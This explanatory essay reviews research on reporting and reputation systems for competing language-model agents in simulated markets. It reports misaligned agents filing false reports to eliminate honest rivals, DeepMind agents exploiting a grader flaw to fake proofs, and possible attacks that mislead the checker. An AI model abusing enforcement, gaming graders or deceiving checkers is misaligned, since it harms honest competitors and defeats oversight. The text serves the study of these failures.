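In the public goods games, an agent that punishes a cooperator ends the round with fewer tokens than if it had done nothing. Agents that compete for customers can profit from such punishment, because removing a rival leaves more business for the rest. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) let competing language-model agents report one another for breaking rules. Agents that broke the rules themselves often used reports to remove honest competitors, so Ye and Steinhardt looked for a reporting system that would be harder to abuse.

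### Three markets and two kinds of agent

In the first of three simulated markets, agents advertise products on social media. Each round, 64 simulated users vote for the post they like best, and an agent's reward is its number of votes. In the second, the program pairs chatbot services at random and gives both the same request. Five simulated users vote, and the winner earns one point. In the third, agents fish in a shared lake. Each may take up to 100 fish a round and earns one point per fish. If the stock falls below 100, the fishery closes for everyone.

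Each market had written rules, adapted from Meta's advertising policies, OpenAI's usage policies and a United Nations code for fisheries. The rules forbade deceptive product claims and harmful advice, for example, and required sustainable fishing. The first two markets had 16 to 64 agents, and the fishery had 4 to 20. Games lasted 15 rounds, and Ye and Steinhardt ran each setting eight times.

Half the agents were meant to comply with the rules and half were not. All ran on versions of Alibaba's Qwen3-Next-80B. Ye and Steinhardt produced some of the non-compliant agents by fine-tuning (further training a finished model) on examples of bad advice and insecure code that had nothing to do with markets or reporting. They fine-tuned the compliant agents in the same games on good advice and secure code, so any difference between the two groups comes from the content of the examples.

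The other non-compliant agents got their character from a prompt. One version told them to win at all costs, a second hinted that they could use the enforcement system to eliminate rivals, and a third told them to do this by filing false reports. Their compliant competitors had a friendly prompt that asked them to report violations.

A separate model, GPT-5 mini, read each agent's actions and reasoning and judged whether the agent had broken a rule. When Ye and Steinhardt compared it with a stronger model, the two agreed on 81 to 89 per cent of agents. Most of the disagreements were violations that GPT-5 mini had missed. Among the agents GPT-5 mini had cleared, the stronger model judged that 13 per cent of the advertisers, 28 per cent of the chatbots and 37 per cent of the fishers had broken a rule. Some of the reports counted as false were therefore justified.

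### False reports against honest competitors

In the simplest version, a single report removes its target for the rest of the game, and nobody checks whether it is true. The fine-tuned non-compliant agents filed many false reports in the advertising and chatbot markets, so good agents disappeared nearly as fast as bad ones. One agent reported a competitor with a similar product and reasoned that "it's always good to eliminate competition".

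If following the rules counts as contributing, a false report by a rule-breaker is antisocial punishment, because the target has contributed more than the punisher. People who punish cooperators may also be competing, in their case for status, but they give up money to do it, whereas these agents gave up nothing and could gain.

Removing one advertiser gave the others only a small gain. With 16 advertisers sharing 64 votes, each gets four on average, and removing one raises the average for the others to about 4.3. With 64 advertisers, the average rises only from 1 to about 1.02. Ye and Steinhardt found that the rate of false reporting did not change noticeably with the number of agents. A selfish agent would behave this way, since any gain is worth having when reporting has no downside, but so would an agent that did not calculate the gain.

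In the chatbot market, it is less clear that false reports helped the agents that made them. A chatbot wins half its matches against equally good rivals, however many there are, so removing a rival helps only if that rival was stronger than average. Removing one can also hurt, because if an odd number of agents remain, one has to sit out the round. The agents may have made false reports out of a general readiness to harm competitors.

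The prompt may also have encouraged false reports. In trial runs the agents rarely reported anyone, so Ye and Steinhardt added a sentence asking every agent to think about its place on the leaderboard and whether its last opponent had broken a rule. An agent could easily connect the two. The compliant agents received the same sentence and filed a much smaller share of false reports, so the wording can't explain the difference between the groups, though it may have raised the total number of false reports.

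The main finding held for a second model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. In the advertising market, non-compliant agents fine-tuned on 20,000 examples filed more false reports than those fine-tuned on 10,000, while compliant agents filed more accurate ones. Fine-tuning the non-compliant agents on bad advice and insecure code changed whom they reported, even though those examples did not teach them anything about reporting.

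### Why reports in the fishery were mostly accurate

The same fine-tuned agents mostly reported real offenders in the fishery. Ye and Steinhardt attribute this to self-interest, since an advertiser loses votes to honest and dishonest rivals alike, whereas a fisher loses most to a rival that overfishes.

The lake can regrow at most 225 fish a round, which gives 12 fishers about 19 each. If one takes 100, the other 11 can take only about 11 each without depleting the stock. Removing the overfisher raises their share by nine fish a round, while removing a fisher who takes only a fair share raises it by less than two.

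An overfisher is therefore the best target, but an agent still gains from removing an honest fisher and could report several others in the same round, so self-interest alone would not have kept the reports accurate. Offences were also easier to recognise in the fishery, because agents saw everyone's catch, while advertisers saw only the 4 to 16 most popular posts and had to judge whether the claims in them were true. Hiding the catches would show how much of the accuracy came from better information.

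In the fishery, agents prompted to win at all costs filed far more false reports than the fine-tuned agents and eliminated most of the population within three rounds. Ye and Steinhardt conclude that fine-tuned agents adapt to the market, while prompted agents follow an aggressive instruction everywhere. But only the prompted agents ran on a version of the model built for long reasoning, which could explain part of the difference.

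An accurate report isn't always prosocial punishment either. When one overfisher reports another that took no more fish than the reporter did, the punishment is antisocial under the definition based on contributions, even though it protects the lake. The same is true of the defectors who punished each other in Dasgupta and Musolesi's simulations.

### Four ways to handle a report

Ye and Steinhardt compared the version without checks, which they call Naive, with four alternatives. In all four, a very small language model reads the target's recent actions and the reporter's stated reason, and the platform removes the target only if this model finds a clear violation.

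**Checked** sends every report to the checker. A liar whose report fails loses nothing and can try again in the next round. If the checker wrongly convicts an innocent agent 10 per cent of the time, an innocent agent that rivals report in all 15 rounds has a 79 per cent chance of removal.

**Backfire** removes the reporter if the checker rejects the report. This stops persistent liars, but it also removes agents that make an honest mistake or whose accurate reports the checker wrongly rejects. If the checker rejects one honest report in five, a compliant agent that files five reports has a 67 per cent chance of being removed.

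**RepVote** keeps a reliability score for each agent. If the checker has confirmed $v$ of its reports and rejected $f$, the score is

$$\rho = \frac{2 + v}{3 + v + f}$$

which starts at 2/3. Each report adds the reporter's score to a running total for the target, and the checker steps in only when that total reaches 2/3. A new agent can trigger a check alone. After one rejected report its score is 1/2, so its next report needs support from another. However, an agent can make up for lies with true reports. As long as fewer than a third of its reports are false, its score stays above 2/3 in the long run.

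**EscRepVote** closes this loophole with penalties that grow. The first rejected report counts as three, the second as six, the third as nine and so on:

$$\rho = \frac{2 + v}{3 + v + \tfrac{3}{2}f(f+1)}$$

An agent with one rejected report and no confirmed ones has a score of 1/3, and two reports from such agents trigger a check. If the agents have two rejected reports each, triggering a check takes four reports, and if they have three each, it takes seven. An agent that files 100 reports can keep its initial score with up to 33 false ones under RepVote, but only five under EscRepVote.

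Ye and Steinhardt prove that under EscRepVote the score of any agent that keeps filing a fixed share of false reports eventually falls to zero. This applies equally to honest agents that make mistakes, though they present it as protection against liars. Suppose the checker rejects one in ten of an honest agent's reports. The agent's score is 2/3 after 20 reports, 0.36 after 100, and 0.06 after 1,000. This hardly matters in a 15-round simulation, but on a permanent platform the agents that reported the most would end up with the least influence, unless old mistakes expired.

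### How the five systems performed

A reporting system can make two kinds of error, removing compliant agents and leaving violators in place. Ye and Steinhardt plot the share of violators removed against the share of compliant agents removed as each game goes on, then divide the area under the curve by the area expected from random removal. A system that always removes violators at twice the rate of compliant agents scores 2. A score of 1 is no better than chance, and a score below 1 means the system tends to remove compliant agents at a higher rate than violators.

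| Market and type of non-compliant agent | Naive | Checked | Backfire | RepVote | EscRepVote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising, fine-tuned | 1.33 | 1.89 | 1.95 | 2.30 | 2.76 |
| Advertising, told to win at all costs | 1.97 | 3.38 | 1.73 | 3.26 | 3.25 |
| Advertising, given a hint to misuse reports | 1.14 | 1.89 | 2.13 | 2.22 | 2.43 |
| Advertising, told to misuse reports | 0.91 | 1.34 | 3.00 | 1.63 | 1.94 |
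| Chatbots, fine-tuned | 1.10 | 1.89 | 0.72 | 1.41 | 2.39 |
| Chatbots, told to win at all costs | 2.18 | 5.07 | 3.87 | 3.35 | 3.93 |
| Chatbots, given a hint to misuse reports | 1.05 | 2.15 | 5.80 | 3.16 | 4.16 |
| Chatbots, told to misuse reports | 0.74 | 1.36 | 6.83 | 1.62 | 1.83 |
| Fishery, fine-tuned | 3.14 | 3.76 | 4.23 | 7.65 | 4.47 |
| Fishery, told to win at all costs | 0.81 | 1.24 | 1.62 | 1.25 | 1.91 |
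| Fishery, given a hint to misuse reports | 0.97 | 1.15 | 2.00 | 1.52 | 1.77 |
| Fishery, told to misuse reports | 0.92 | 0.92 | 2.45 | 1.56 | 2.23 |

EscRepVote came first or second in 11 of the 12 settings and never scored below 1.77. Ye and Steinhardt report that their best system caught the same share of violators as Naive but removed half the share of compliant agents. Because the score compares these two rates, it does not show how many violators were still active at the end. EscRepVote also removed violators more slowly than some alternatives.

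Small differences in the table may be due to chance. In a separate test with four runs per setting, the same version of EscRepVote scored 3.40 against fine-tuned advertisers, compared with 2.76 in the table, and 3.13 against chatbots told to win at all costs, compared with 3.93. Its lead over RepVote is smaller than these differences in several rows, though it scored higher in 10 of the 12 rows.

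EscRepVote falls furthest behind the best alternative when agents are explicitly instructed to file false reports. Among chatbots with such instructions, it scored 1.83, while Backfire scored 6.83. Backfire removes these agents as soon as the checker rejects one of their many false reports. Under EscRepVote, a liar loses influence but stays in the market, where it can keep breaking the other rules until another agent reports it. With fine-tuned chatbots, however, Backfire removed compliant agents faster than violators, so an operator who doesn't know which kind of agent to expect has good reason to prefer EscRepVote.

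The simulations also leave out some obvious attacks. An agent with a low score could return under a new name with a score of 2/3, if the platform let it. An agent could also word its accusation to mislead the checker, which has to read it. Ye and Steinhardt acknowledge that a sophisticated adversary could target the checker and that they did not test this.

### What a report costs its author

Except in Backfire, an agent can report another by writing a line of text, and it loses no reward for doing so. The target does not learn who reported it, so it can't retaliate against the reporter. In the volunteer's dilemma, every agent should act when acting doesn't reduce its reward, because it gains nothing by leaving enforcement to others.

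Agents don't always report violations, even when reporting is free. In the chatbot trials, compliant agents overlooked obvious violations until the prompt included a reminder to look. This was inattention rather than second-order free riding, because the agents gained nothing by it. The main experiments can't show how often agents would report on their own initiative, since the instructions made reporting violations every agent's responsibility.

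Letting agents punish at little loss to themselves also removes the restraint on antisocial punishment. In the Boston and Athens experiments, participants had to spend tokens to punish a cooperator. An advertiser that files a false report risks nothing under Naive or Checked and may gain votes.

With backfire, reporting can again hurt the reporter, so the second-order problem returns. Among the 16 advertisers with four votes each, a reporter gains about 0.27 votes a round if the checker confirms the report and loses all four if the checker rejects it. Reporting is therefore worthwhile for a selfish agent only if the chance of rejection is below one in 16, even when the agent is sure that the target broke a rule. The 14 advertisers who are neither the reporter nor the target gain just as much from a confirmed report and risk nothing.

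EscRepVote avoids most of this conflict because a rejected report reduces the reporter's influence but not its reward. An honest agent can be wrong occasionally without losing much influence, but a frequent liar's reports stop triggering checks. In the reinforcement-learning populations, by contrast, agents lost points by punishing, and a good reputation did not make up for the loss.

### Enforcement with and without a platform

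In these markets, the agents' only part in enforcement is to accuse each other. The platform writes the rules, runs the checker, keeps the scores and removes offenders. In Köster and colleagues' berry world, by contrast, a program identified offenders and the agents punished them.

The platform also does the work of enforcement, which is easier on agents than pool punishment because they get a common enforcer without paying into a fund. Under Checked, the amount of checking grows with the number of reports, so agents can greatly increase the platform's work by flooding it with accusations. EscRepVote needed less checking than Checked in eight of the 12 settings, but up to 71 per cent more in the other four.

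Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, describes a Google DeepMind experiment in which agents reported cheating but no one acted on the reports. The 100 agents, running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, worked on 71 mathematical problems under instructions not to cheat. One found a flaw in the automatic grader, and within 27 minutes the trick had spread and agents had "solved" the remaining 34 problems. Of the 38 agents that knew about the trick, 14 cheated and 24 refused and protested without being asked, for example by warning others or filing complaints. The other 62 never noticed it.

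Some objectors also gave up a chance of credit. One stopped proving theorems until the organisers restored order, and honest agents spent time on real proofs while cheats claimed the same problems. But nobody was monitoring the complaint channel, and the agents had no way to remove a false proof or penalise its author, so the cheating continued. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* notes that this was a case study and that the researchers had not set out to test for cheating. The run shows that some agents will enforce a rule even when they lose a chance of credit by doing so, but a single run can't establish how often agents would object.

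Agents that deal with each other repeatedly don't need a platform if they can refuse to cooperate. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026), language-model agents share gossip about each other's behaviour and use it to decide whom to help, much as in Panchanathan and Boyd's model. The experiment added two attackers that never cooperated, praised each other and spread false criticism of the rest. With most of the models tested, the regular agents still earned more than the attackers. The more capable models compared reports from different sources, discounted the false criticism and cooperated less with the attackers. Even so, agents sometimes praised defectors or criticised cooperators. Two liars are also much easier to counter than the non-compliant half of the population in Ye and Steinhardt's markets.
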